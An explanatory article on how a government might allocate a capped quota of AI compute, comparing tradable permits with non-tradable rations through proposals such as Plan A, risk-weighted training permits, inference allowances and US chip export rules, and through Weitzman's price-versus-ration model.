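# Tradable permits or non-tradable rations: how to allocate a limited quota of AI compute

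## What a compute quota is, and the choices in allocating one

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. It comes from specialised chips housed by the thousand in data centres, and can be counted in chips or in operations performed (usually floating-point operations, or FLOP). A government could limit compute by setting a cap on the total that all holders together may have or use. Each holder's share of the cap is its quota. A quota is a permit if the holder may sell or lease it, and a ration if only the holder may use it.

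People want a cap for different reasons. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes limits on compute as a way to slow AI development so that safety work might catch up, without endorsing the idea. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) aims to reduce energy use and help small, efficient firms financially. Christoph's article for the World Economic Forum, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes making developers with weak safeguards pay more for the same compute. If a cap is lower than the total compute developers would like to buy, someone has to decide who gets less than they want.

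### Why compute can be counted

Sastry and colleagues argue that a government can limit compute, and they compare it with the other inputs to AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. Anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, and the original owner still has it, but while one developer runs a job on a chip, nobody else can use that capacity. Whoever holds the chip can also shut a user out, if necessary by cutting the power. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a building with a very large power supply, which is hard to hide. Few companies make the chips. In 2024 the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML built.

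Metering compute is already routine. Christoph points out that cloud companies track use to the GPU-hour, which is one hour on one graphics processing unit (the most common kind of AI chip).

Counting different chips together requires a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia chip. *AI Chip Sales*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, calculates it by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The world's stock of AI chips had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), and it drew more than 10 gigawatts of power.

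The conversion is rough because it relies on paper specifications and ignores differences in memory and software. Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training. The inaccuracy would matter under a quota, because developers would choose chips that do more useful work than their rating implies.

Officials have nonetheless begun to write such numbers into law. A US Commerce Department rule of 16 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives companies from China and certain other countries access to more than 12,000,000 units of "aggregate TPP". TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the bit width of the numbers it processes. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s, and ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts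 it at 760.

Proposed compute quotas do not cover all compute. Plan A, a 2026 scenario by Larsen and colleagues in which governments cap the production of compute, exempts ordinary consumer hardware. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, this exemption would be reconsidered only if consumer production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level.

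### What a quota can limit

A limit can apply to the chips a company holds, to the operations it uses in a year, or to the size of a single training run.

Chips held are the easiest to inspect, but the company that holds a chip is often not the one that uses it. Epoch AI estimates that five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use. Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), while its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, used perhaps 1.6 million. So a cap on chips held would bind Google and Microsoft first and affect OpenAI through the rental market, whereas a cap on use would bind OpenAI directly.

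Renting compute also complicates a ban on trading quota. If the quota applies to the chips a company holds, every cloud contract lets one company use another's quota, so a government that forbids transfers has to say whether these contracts count as transfers.

A limit on operations per year applies to the computing a developer does rather than the hardware it owns, but it requires metering every job. The limit need not cover all uses. Bornstein and Bedi would limit only inference, the running of finished models for customers, and Christoph would limit only high-stakes training runs.

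A per-run ceiling differs from a quota because it limits the size of each training run, not the total compute used. Suppose a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second. It then performs roughly 1.3 × 10^22 operations a year, and 100,000 such chips perform 1.3 × 10^27. With a ceiling of 10^25 operations per run, the owner of those chips could lawfully train about 125 models a year just below the ceiling, then buy another 100,000 chips and train 125 more. Nobody else would have to give up any compute, so nobody has to decide who gets what. A bill now before the US Congress sets a threshold of this kind. It would halt work on every AI system whose training took 10^25 operations or more, according to *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026), a column hostile to the bill.

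A cap on total compute has to be divided among developers. If the total is 5 million H100-equivalents and one developer gets 2 million, the rest have 3 million between them. A uniform limit per company counts as a ceiling here, because it doesn't fix the total unless the government also fixes the number of companies.

Sastry and colleagues use "compute quota" differently, to mean a limit on how many AI chips manufacturers may produce each year. Such a limit slows growth in the total supply of chips but leaves their allocation to the market. They acknowledge that it would not help a government choose who gets chips, except by pricing some buyers out.

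### First handout and later transfer

Anyone who sets a cap must decide how to distribute the quotas at first (the initial allocation) and whether holders may transfer them afterwards. These two choices are easy to confuse.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of the compute that five developers used at the end of 2025: OpenAI 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1.00 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. The total is 6.13 million. To illustrate the first choice, suppose a government capped the five at a combined 5 million.

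Allocation by past use, called grandfathering in carbon markets, would give each developer 82% of what it had, or 1.42 million for OpenAI and 0.50 million for SpaceXAI. The government would need good records, because any dispute over a developer's past use would also be a dispute over its quota. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind, for example, has a 90% interval of 1.0 to 2.5 million.

Equal shares would give everyone 1 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI would lose more than two fifths of its compute, Meta's laboratory would have about the same amount as before, and SpaceXAI would receive about 385,000 more than it had been using. Bornstein and Bedi reject equal shares because a company with hundreds of millions of users would have to turn some of them away.

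Bornstein and Bedi prefer a benchmark. Their formula is A = O × B × C, where A is a company's allowance of power, O the number of operations it runs, B a standard amount of power per operation, and C a factor that the regulator can raise or lower, for instance to punish earlier violations. If C is 1, a developer that needs 20% less power per operation than the standard can run 1.25 times as many operations on its allowance, or sell the surplus. The formula rewards efficiency, but O has no upper limit, so allowances grow as companies run more operations. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall each year and bring total operations down with it, but companies could run more operations even as the benchmark falls. A regulator who wanted a firm cap would have to scale all the allowances down to fit.

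Under official judgement, a ministry or agency weighs the applicants and their projects. The "compute reserve" that Sastry and colleagues discuss could work this way. A public body would buy up leading chips at market value, then resell them or lease time on them, and it could refuse large orders from buyers it had not vetted.

The remaining rule is an auction. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) quotes Plan A, in which the state sells permits to build compute to the highest bidder. Bornstein and Bedi oppose making companies pay, arguing that companies would move abroad to avoid the cost.

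Any of these allocation rules can be used with or without trading. Under equal shares, for example, SpaceXAI would have 385,000 to spare, which it might or might not be allowed to sell to OpenAI.

| Initial allocation | Holder may sell or lease | Only the holder may use |
|---|---|---|
| Free, by formula | Bornstein and Bedi's yearly inference allowances, which an efficient firm can sell | Each of five developers gets 1 million H100-equivalents, and spare capacity stays idle |
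| Auction | Plan A's permits to build compute, which buyers may trade freely | A developer bids for next year's operations and returns what it does not use |
| Official judgement | A ministry grants a university 50,000 H100-equivalents, and the university leases half to a chatbot company | A ministry grants the same amount for a named research project and takes back the remainder |

"Cap-and-trade" refers to the middle column but doesn't specify the row, which is how permits are first handed out. Someone who objects that an auction favours rich companies is objecting to the choice of row. Free shares would answer that objection to the initial handout, though they may have little effect on who ends up holding the permits.

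Coupons can appear anywhere in the table. An authority issues them, and a buyer must surrender them to get the scarce good, with or without also paying money. For example, a developer might pay Nvidia the usual price for a chip and hand over one coupon per H100-equivalent. The coupons are permits if the developer may sell them and rations if it may not.

### What scarcity is worth, and who collects it

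Suppose a quota lets developers A, B and C use 30 units of compute in total, and each unit costs $4 million to buy and run. A's first unit is worth $26 million to it, and each further unit is worth $1 million less than the one before. B's first unit is worth $20 million and C's is worth $14 million, with the same decline. Without the quota, each developer would buy until the next unit was worth no more than it cost, and together they would buy 48 units.

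| Developer | Units without a cap | Units under an equal ration | Worth of one more unit at that ration | Units after trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | 10 | $16 million | 16 |
| B | 16 | 10 | $10 million | 10 |
| C | 10 | 10 | $4 million | 4 |

The fourth column gives each developer's shadow value, which is what one more unit would be worth to it at its present quota. When shadow values differ, a transfer can create a gain. If C transfers six units to A, A gets $81 million of use from units that were worth $45 million to C, a total gain of $36 million for the three developers. After that, one more unit is worth $10 million to each of them, so trade stops.

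Under the cap, a unit of compute that costs $4 million is worth $10 million at the margin. The $6 million difference is the scarcity rent, the value a quota has because the cap limits compute to less than buyers would otherwise buy. A permit would sell for $6 million, so the 30 permits together are worth $180 million.

The allocation rule determines who gets the $180 million. If the government gives tradable permits away in equal shares, each developer receives $60 million worth, and A pays C $36 million for six permits. If it gives them away based on past use, A receives $82.5 million worth and C $37.5 million. In an auction, the developers end up with the same 16, 10 and 4 units, but the government collects the whole $180 million. Plan A would pay out its auction revenue as a universal "Citizen's Dividend", but *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* remarks that the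 compute would still belong to a narrow group of owners.

An official ration that nobody may sell has no market price, and its holders receive the rent as cheap compute. With 10 units each, A would value another unit at $12 million more than it costs, while C would value another at no more than it costs. If officials choose the recipients case by case, applicants will also spend money trying to win them over, which uses up part of the rent.

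All of this assumes that chips keep selling at the old price. A dominant chipmaker could raise its price and take some of the rent. Under a limit on chip output with no quotas for buyers, the price in this example would rise to $10 million and the sellers would collect all the rent. Sastry and colleagues doubt that real chipmakers would come out ahead, because they already have considerable power over prices and a quota would probably cost them more in lost sales than it gained them. The example also counts only what compute is worth to each developer, not what A's six extra units are worth to the public.

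### Three questions about permits and rations

The best reason to think trading would concentrate compute among the richest developers is that permits go to whoever pays most, and a rich company may pay both to use compute and to keep it from a rival. The best reply is that a small developer sells only when the money is worth more to it than the compute, and it can use that money to grow.

A ban on trading might drive developers to acquire compute covertly, by obtaining or using more than their quota and hiding it from the regulator. With trade, A can lawfully buy another unit for $10 million. Under the equal ration, A would pay up to $16 million for one but has no lawful seller. But every cap gives someone a reason to cheat, and a ban leaves each chip with only one lawful user, which makes a misplaced chip easier for an inspector to spot.

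The case for allocating a scarce input by coupon is strongest when a developer's ability to pay is a poor guide to what its work is worth to everyone else. The case for using prices instead is strongest when officials cannot find out the shadow values, which in the example only A, B and C know.

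## Compute limits that have been proposed or enacted, and how they share out the total

Tradable compute permits have so far only been proposed. The United States has enacted limits on how many AI chips other countries may buy, but buyers could not resell their shares. The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 set a limit for most countries, and a rule of January 2026 based the limit for China on chip sales within the United States.

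| Scheme | What it limits | Who gets a quota | May the holder sell it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Growth in each country's chips and robots | Countries by agreement, then companies by auction | Companies may |
| Christoph's permits | Compute for high-stakes training runs | Developers, by auction | Yes |
| Bornstein and Bedi's allowances | Power used to run finished models | Companies above a size threshold, free of charge | Yes |
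| AI Diffusion rule | Advanced chips exported to most countries | Countries, and data-centre operators with US approval | No |
| January 2026 rule on China | Exports of certain advanced chips to China | Buyers with a US licence | No |

### Plan A: permits for the highest bidder

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, recommends Plan A but does not forecast it. Under the plan, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow AI research, and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project gives something like Plan A a 5 to 20% chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo.

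The countries in the deal introduce permits when AI-run factories start to multiply. They confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, monitor the zones much as they monitor data centres, and limit how fast each country may add chips and robots. Each government then sells permits to build chips and robots, and buyers may trade the permits freely.

Rodriguez and Cox give the growth limit as one doubling a year, but the correct figure is the one in the scenario's own text, which lets production of chips and robots grow "4x" a year. The doubling probably comes from the growth of the economy as a whole, which is about 85% a year around 2032 in the scenario. The American cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032 would rise to 20 billion in 2033 at the scenario's rate, but to only 10 billion if it doubled. Even 5 billion is more than 300 times the world's stock in January 2026, and it restricts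 companies in the scenario only because they want still more.

A permit to build one robot costs about $200,000 in 2032. The price of a compute permit has to be inferred, but the dividend paid to American adults gives a rough upper limit. The government funds this dividend with most of its permit fees, starting at $45,000 per adult in 2032 and reaching $1 million by 2035, according to Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab*. For about 270 million adults, the first payment comes to $12 trillion. That is more than half of the fees, so the total is below about $24 trillion. The American cap of 80 million robots would bring in $16 trillion if every robot needed a permit that year, leaving at most about $8 trillion for 5 billion H100-equivalents, or about $1,700 each. If only the year's new robots and chips needed permits, the limit would be about $3,300. Both limits assume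 that permit fees are the dividend's only source of money. An H100 now costs about $40,000, according to Astral Codex Ten, though chips would presumably be much cheaper by 2032.

Before any auction, the US and China have to divide the caps between them, and every simple rule favours one side. Shares in proportion to existing stocks would favour the US in chips and China in robots. Shares in proportion to population would give China about four times as much of both as the US. The two governments could trade a concession on chips for one on robots, but they would first have to agree on what counts as a robot, which could delay the deal. *ai 2040 is it actually a deal* doubts that democracies other than the US would have any real say, because China would object to a system in which they could outvote it.

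Kokotajlo thinks a monopoly or oligopoly on AI would be terrible. To prevent one, he relies on companies publishing their research so that others can catch up, rather than on the permits. Under Plan A, the leading companies publish their algorithms but keep their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private, according to an unofficial *Executive summary* of the scenario. A newcomer would then know exactly how OpenAI trains its models but would still have to outbid OpenAI for permits, so the ability to pay would matter more. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* likens the scheme to a tax on chips and robots that pays for a basic income, which would make incomes more equal without spreading ownership.

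The same paper considers the permits harder to evade than a tax. A company must buy a permit before it builds anything, whereas a tax on finished data centres depends on values that the owner can misreport or move abroad. The scenario also predicts that covert projects would fail. It estimates that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that countries could declare, and that a project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. Consumer hardware is not much of a loophole either. Astral Codex Ten argues that communication delays between chips and limited memory make a small chip far less useful for AI than its rating suggests.

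The 99% figure is less reassuring later in the scenario. One per cent of the world's stock in January 2026 was about 150,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of what SpaceXAI was using. One per cent of the American cap in 2032 is 50 million, more than three times what the whole world had in January 2026. The *Executive summary* reports a related point from Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, that a failure of verification would do more harm the more data centres the countries build. This is one reason the plan keeps model weights private, because a covert project that obtained a capable model could improve it quickly. Plan A's other safeguard is to build each side's new data centres where the other side could seize them. American ones would go to Mongolia and Chinese ones to Canada, and the owners would destroy them if the deal collapsed. Companies would bid less for permits because of that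 risk.

### Permits that depend on safeguards

Christoph's February 2026 proposal covers much less compute. A regulator would use the amount of compute and other signs of capability to decide which training runs are high-stakes, and would cap the compute available for those runs in a given period. Developers would buy permits at auction and could trade them.

The number of permits a run needs depends on a risk multiplier, which the regulator sets with the help of independent evaluations. Christoph gives no values for the multiplier, so suppose it is 0.8 for a developer with strong safeguards and 1.5 for one with weak safeguards. For a run of 10^26 operations, the first developer needs permits for 8 × 10^25 operations and the second needs permits for 1.5 × 10^26. At the same permit price, the second developer pays almost twice as much for permits.

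With these multipliers, total compute can vary even when the number of permits is fixed. If the regulator issues permits for 10^27 operations and every developer reaches a multiplier of 0.8, together they can perform 1.25 × 10^27. The regulator may want this if safer runs are less of a worry. To hold compute steady, it would have to issue fewer permits as safeguards improved. The scheme also depends on evaluators being able to measure risk.

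Christoph is troubled that a few firms dominate frontier AI, but his remedy is aimed at countries rather than small developers. The auction revenue would pay for auditors and evaluation facilities in countries that lack them. Among developers, he expects trade to move scarce compute to "the highest-value uses", which treats a developer's willingness to pay as the measure of value. He proposes no limit on how many permits one company may hold.

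He proposes random audits to deter evasion, with penalties that rise for repeat violations, so that complying costs less than cheating. If the permits for a run cost $100 million and audits catch one cheat in ten, the penalty has to exceed $1 billion. He acknowledges that developers might split a large job into pieces below the threshold. A developer who did this successfully would need no permits, so being able to buy them from others would make little difference.

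### Free allowances for running models

Bornstein and Bedi's yearly allowances cover inference but not training, and follow the benchmark formula described earlier. A company may use them, sell them or save them for a later year. Based on the paper's figures of 2.5 billion prompts a day and 0.34 watt-hours per prompt, OpenAI would draw about 35 megawatts on average, or 35 allowances of one megawatt each.

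Bornstein and Bedi expect their allowance scheme to make the industry less concentrated. A small, efficient company could sell spare allowances to stay in business or buy more hardware. The regulator could also cut the allowances of a company that behaved monopolistically. But only companies above a certain amount of computing receive allowances, so a university or start-up below that threshold would have none to sell, although the paper names academics among the intended beneficiaries. The scheme also leaves training uncapped, which lets the largest developers move capacity from serving customers to training bigger models.

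Bornstein and Bedi propose free allowances to discourage companies from relocating to evade the limit, which they call "AI leakage". They would also penalise companies harshly for exceeding their allowances. It is less clear how a regulator would catch a company that labelled its inference as training, since both can run on the same chips and only one needs allowances.

### What the inference theorem proves

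Bornstein and Bedi offer a proof that companies run fewer operations under their system. The algebra is right, but the reduction comes entirely from a permit price they assume.

In their model, a company chooses x, the number of operations it runs in a year. More operations improve performance with diminishing returns. The model represents this as a loss of 1/x^k, which the company wants to keep small, where k is a positive constant. Each operation costs a. Without a cap, the company maximises

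u = −x^(−k) − ax.

It keeps adding operations until the next one improves performance by only as much as it costs, which happens when k·x^(−k−1) = a. Solving for x gives

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

Now give the company a quota of F operations and let it trade at a price of b per operation. It sells y operations' worth of quota, or buys if y is negative, and its own use plus its sales cannot exceed F. Unsold quota earns nothing in a one-year model, so the company sells whatever it doesn't use, and y = F − x. It then maximises

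u = −x^(−k) − (a + b)x + bF.

Running an operation now costs a + b, because the company gives up the chance to sell that part of its quota. The solution is

x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)),

which is smaller than before whenever b is above zero.

The quota F appears only in the last term, bF, which is a fixed sum of money, so it makes the company richer or poorer without changing how much it computes. If k = 1 and a = b = 0.01, the company runs 10 operations without a cap and 7.07 with trading, whatever its quota. With a quota of 10 it sells 2.93, with a quota of 5 it buys 2.07, and with a quota of 1,000 it sells 992.93.

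But the model has no buyers for these permits. If all companies are identical and each has a quota of 10, then at a price of 0.01 each wants to sell 2.93 permits and none wants to buy. The price would fall to zero and each company would run 10 operations, as it did before the scheme began.

A market would set b so that total use equals total quota. For identical companies this means

b = k/F^(k+1) − a,

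as long as F is less than they would use without a cap. Otherwise the price is zero. In the example, a quota of 7.07 each produces a price of 0.01, and a quota of 5 produces a price of 0.03. So the size of the cap determines the price, and the price determines how much companies compute. Bornstein and Bedi leave out the first step, so their theorem predicts the same reduction under a cap too loose to restrict anyone.

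Their simulations also show that a company can be better off under the scheme than with no cap. In the example, a company with a quota of 10 improves from −0.200 to −0.183. That gain comes from other companies' payments. When the market clears, these payments cancel out across the group, leaving each company's performance minus its running costs. Each company had already maximized that difference without a cap, so a cap that reduces anyone's use must leave developers worse off as a group, even if some of them profit. A cap may still be justified for reasons outside the model, such as lower emissions.

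The theorem also assumes that F is fixed, but under the benchmark formula a company's allowance depends on how much it computes. If the regulator counts this year's operations, each operation a company runs earns it an allowance for r operations, where r is the benchmark power per operation divided by the company's own power per operation (with the regulator's adjustment factor set to 1). The net cost of an operation is then a + b(1 − r).

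With a and b still at 0.01, a company at the benchmark has r = 1. Its allowance grows as fast as its use, so it pays only a and runs 10 operations, as if there were no cap. A company that needs 20% less power has r = 1.25 and runs 11.5, more than it would without the scheme. One that needs 25% more power has r = 0.8 and runs 9.1. The formula shifts computing towards efficient companies, as Bornstein and Bedi want, but it may not reduce the total.

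One option for measuring output is a two-year rolling average, which the EU uses for carbon. This would delay the reward for running more operations but not remove it. A benchmark that fell each year would lower r for everyone and restore part of the incentive to cut back.

### Export quotas that nobody could resell

The AI Diffusion rule sorted countries into three groups. The US and 18 close allies faced no limit on advanced chips. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could get almost none. Each of the other 120 or so countries could import roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027. India and Luxembourg had the same limit, although a government could double its limit by signing a technology agreement with the US.

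Under the rule, the US Commerce Department would approve export licences for a country until its allocation ran out. Sending chips on to another country also required US permission, so Switzerland could not sell an unused part of its allocation to Poland. The rule did not fix a world total, since the US and its allies could buy as much as they liked.

Data-centre operators with American approval could exceed the country limits. One kind of approval allowed a company up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents in a country by the end of 2027, more than six times the ordinary allocation for the whole country. Another kind allowed an operator based in the US or an allied country to place up to 7% of its AI compute in any one country outside the allied group, and up to 25% in all of them together.

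The 7% rule gave the largest allowances to the largest companies. An operator with 5 million H100-equivalents, about what Google owns, could put 350,000 in one country, while a competitor a tenth that size could put 35,000 there. Neither could buy the other's allowance, so the larger company's advantage came from the formula rather than from trade. Banning the sale of quotas does little for small companies if the quotas are proportional to size.

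The rule also exempted small orders. A buyer could import about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence, and these didn't count towards the country's limit. This spared universities and small firms a lot of paperwork, but 30 such buyers could import 51,000 a year on top of the country's limit. A company might have set up several buyers to import more. The Commerce Department withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, so nobody found out how often this would happen.

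The January 2026 rule on China instead allowed exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200, case by case, provided that the total processing power of each chip model shipped to China was no more than half of what American customers received. China's limit therefore depended on how many of the same chips Americans bought. The rule set no shares for individual Chinese companies, so the chipmaker and the officials who granted licences decided how to divide the total. A company that got no chips could still try to rent compute abroad, which the Commerce Department's rule of November 2026 restricts.

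### Ceilings and delays, which leave nothing to divide

Draft treaties on AI often limit compute, but usually by capping each training run rather than the total. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the US and China that would halt dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications available. The draft agreement bans training runs above 10^24 operations and monitors those above 10^22. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a thousand chips would reach 10^24 operations in about a month.

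In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty around what they called a global compute cap. Despite its name, the cap would not limit total compute, but would ban developing any AI system with more than an agreed amount. Such a limit stops a rich developer from using its money to build a larger model, but not from serving many more customers than its rivals.

Kokotajlo also suggests a rule that could come before any international deal, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Companies would have to use, for example, 80% of their compute to serve customers and at most 20% for research and development. At the end of 2025, the rule would have limited OpenAI to about 350,000 H100-equivalents for research and SpaceXAI to about 125,000. Either company could raise its limit by one H100-equivalent for every five it added to its total. Nobody would have to hand out quotas, but a company with many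 paying customers could expand its research more easily than one with few.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed limits on models or on the timing of their development. These limits do not restrict how much compute a company may hold, so they set no total to share out. A developer that had to wait before training its next model could use the time to buy more chips.

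## When a price puts a scarce good in better hands than equal rations do

Christoph expects trade to move scarce compute to its "highest-value uses". Whether it would depends on why some buyers pay more than others, since they may have more use for the good or just more money. Prices can therefore direct the good to richer buyers who have less use for it, while equal rations ignore differences in how much use people have for it. Weitzman (1977), in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective in Getting a Commodity*, works out which of these faults does more harm.

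Weitzman has in mind goods such as basic food, medical care and legal aid, which many people want to go to whoever needs them most, regardless of income. He admits that this departs from standard welfare economics, which judges an allocation by people's own preferences. The economist James Tobin held a similar view. According to Dimand (2003), Tobin wanted, in *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality*, to give poor people cash and leave market prices alone, but to distribute essentials equally outside the market. Compute isn't essential to life, so a case for treating it this way has to rest on what developers do with it. The arithmetic is the same for compute as for essentials, and it is easiest to follow with households first.

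### Weitzman's comparison

Suppose a household buys

x = A + e − Bλp

units at price p. A is what the average household would take if the good were free, and B is how strongly a higher price reduces demand. The household's special need, e, is how much more or less it would buy than other households with the same income, and it averages zero. How much a unit of money matters to the household is λ, which averages 1. A price of 10 feels like 15 to a poor household with λ = 1.5, and like 5 to a rich one with λ = 0.5.

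This demand curve comes from diminishing returns. Weitzman assumes that x units have a usefulness to a household of [(A + e)x − x²/2]/B. The household buys until the next unit is worth no more to it than the money it costs, which happens when (A + e − x)/B = λp.

Let m be the supply per household. If money mattered equally to everyone, each household would buy m + e at the market-clearing price. Weitzman takes this as the ideal allocation and judges each method by its average squared distance from it.

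An equal ration gives everyone m, so a household with special need e gets e units too few. The average of e² is the variance of e:

ration loss = V(e).

With a price, the average household buys A − Bp, which has to equal the supply m. So A = m + Bp, and a household buys

x = m + Bp + e − Bλp = m + e + Bp(1 − λ).

The household's special need is met in full. Its error is Bp(1 − λ), which depends only on how much money matters to it, and so

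price loss = B²p²V(λ).

Prices do better than equal rations when V(e) is greater than B²p²V(λ), that is, when needs differ more than means do, with B²p² converting differences in means into units of the good.

Weitzman chose squared errors for simplicity, but with his formula for usefulness, their sum divided by 2B is exactly the total usefulness lost compared with the ideal. He also assumes that need and income are unrelated. A correlation between them would not add a term to either loss, because the ration error contains only e and the price error contains only λ. Weitzman's footnote saying that it would add a term to one of them is wrong.

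### Three households and 30 units

Suppose there are 30 units for three households, with A = 20 and B = 1. Then m = 10 and the price is 10. The households have λ = 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the third is the poorest and has the greatest need. In the same order, their special needs are −3, 0 and +3 in the narrow case and −6, 0 and +6 in the wide case.

| Household | λ | Ideal, narrow needs | Buys, narrow needs | Ideal, wide needs | Buys, wide needs |
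|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 0.5 | 7 | 12 | 4 | 9 |
| Middle | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Poor | 1.5 | 13 | 8 | 16 | 11 |

In both cases the rich household buys five units too many and the poor one five too few. The variance of λ is 1/6, so the loss under a price is 100/6, or 16.7. Equal rations of 10 lose 6 when needs vary a little and 24 when they vary a lot. The market gives the most to the household that needs the least when needs vary a little, but when they vary a lot it at least gives more to households that need more.

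Scarcity strengthens the case for rations. If the supply falls to 21 units, the price rises to 13 and the loss from allocating by price rises to 28.2, while the loss from rations stays at 24 when needs vary widely. The two methods lose the same amount when the supply is 24 units. If this carries over to compute, the case for rations is stronger under a tight cap than a loose one.

Weitzman also mentions Tobin's 1970 point that the choice between prices and quotas can depend on how much supply responds to price. A higher price normally leads producers to supply more of a good, but it can't do so under a cap on total compute, so prices lose one of their usual advantages.

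The comparison leaves out the 300 that the households in the example pay for their 30 units. Weitzman warns that where this revenue goes may matter more than anything in his model.

### Rations that can be resold

Suppose each household gets ten free tickets, each good for one unit, and may sell them. In Weitzman's model the tickets sell for 10, and each household ends up with the amount it would buy if the good were sold at a price. With narrow needs, the poor household sells two tickets to the rich one.

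Both households consider themselves better off after the sale, but the loss rises from 6 to 16.7. The rich household gains 12 in usefulness from the two units, while the poor one loses 28. The poor household sells anyway because the 20 it receives in cash is worth 30 to it. Weitzman accepts that everyone gains, by the ordinary standard, from being able to sell ration tickets. He denies only that this must get more of the good to those who need it most.

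A government has the same choice with compute. It should let small developers sell their share if it wants them to be better off, but if it wants them to have more compute, their willingness to sell doesn't show that selling serves that goal.

Sah (1987), in *Queues, Rations, and Market*, measures how well off people are rather than how well the good matches their needs, and he counts the scarcity profits that Weitzman leaves out. In an unregulated market these profits go to the owners of the firms that sell the good, and Sah assumes the poor own no share of these firms. He ranks four systems from best to worst for the poor: rations they can resell, rations they can't, queues, and the market. The rich do best in the market if they own more of the good than they would consume under the other systems.

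Allowing resale can hurt some people even though nobody has to trade, because it changes who bothers to claim a ration. Sah shows this and credits the reason to Tobin (1952), in *A Survey of the Theory of Rationing*. Suppose state shops sell 30 units at $4 each to three households. If the poorest wants only four units, the shops can let the other two have 13 each. Once resale is legal and the resale price is $10, every household claims its full share, so each gets 10.

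The poor household makes $60 by reselling all ten units. It could use $24 of that to cover the extra cost of buying four back, so it is at least $36 better off. But a household that ends up with 12 units is worse off, because it has to buy two of them at $10 and it used to get 13 at $4.

Something similar could happen to Anthropic. In the earlier example, five developers have equal shares of a combined cap of 5 million H100-equivalents. Suppose that at ordinary cost each wants as much compute as Epoch AI estimates it used at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI would leave about 0.38 million of its share unclaimed. If trade is illegal and officials redistribute the leftover compute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could each have 1.13 million, nearly all of the 1.19 million Anthropic was using. With trade, SpaceXAI would claim its full million and sell the surplus, and Anthropic would have to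 pay for anything above a million. If Anthropic ended up with between 1 and 1.13 million, it would have been better off under the ban.

This depends on officials handing out the unclaimed quota promptly. If they let it sit idle, the ban helps nobody in the example. Running a ban also costs money. *Which allocation system is more effective in getting a commodity to those* (1996), which extends Weitzman's model, treats the government's distribution costs as a disadvantage of rations without resale.

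### When the buyers are companies

λ measures what a household gives up elsewhere when it spends money, or the return a developer gives up elsewhere when it spends a dollar on compute.

If capital markets worked perfectly, investors would fund every project expected to return more than it cost. No developer would have to drop a good project to pay for compute, so λ would be 1 for all of them. The price loss would be zero, while equal rations would still lose V(e). There would be no case for rations even if one developer were a hundred times richer than another, because wealth would no longer affect what anyone could afford.

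A price can put compute in the wrong hands when firms have unequal access to finance. Che, Gale and Kim (2013), in *Assigning Resources to Budget-Constrained Agents*, list several reasons why a buyer may be unable to borrow against a productive asset. Investors may be unable to estimate its returns, the owner may be able to hide the proceeds, and the asset may lose value as collateral if the owner neglects it. These problems would limit a start-up with an untested training method more than Google, which can pay for compute out of its advertising profits.

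But funding has to be quite unequal before rations do better than prices. Suppose a dollar spent on compute costs the best-funded of three developers $1 of other returns, the middle one $1.25 and the worst-funded $1.50. Dividing by the average gives λ = 0.8, 1 and 1.2. With A, B and the supply as before, the price loss is 2.7, so prices do better even when needs are narrow. For prices and rations to tie, a dollar would have to matter almost 1.9 times as much to the worst-funded developer as to the best-funded if needs are narrow, and four times as much if they are wide.

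If need and funding are unrelated, Weitzman's condition means that a price does better than equal rations when differences in need account for more than half the variance in purchases at the market price. That variance is V(e) + B²p²V(λ), where V(e) is the part due to need. By Epoch AI's median estimates, the five developers' compute use at the end of 2025 had a standard deviation of about 0.40 million H100-equivalents. A price would do better than equal rations if their use would still have a standard deviation above 0.28 million were all five equally well funded.

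The estimates can't show whether they would. OpenAI may use more compute than SpaceXAI because it has more users or because investors gave it more money. These two causes are hard to separate, since investors give money to companies with users.

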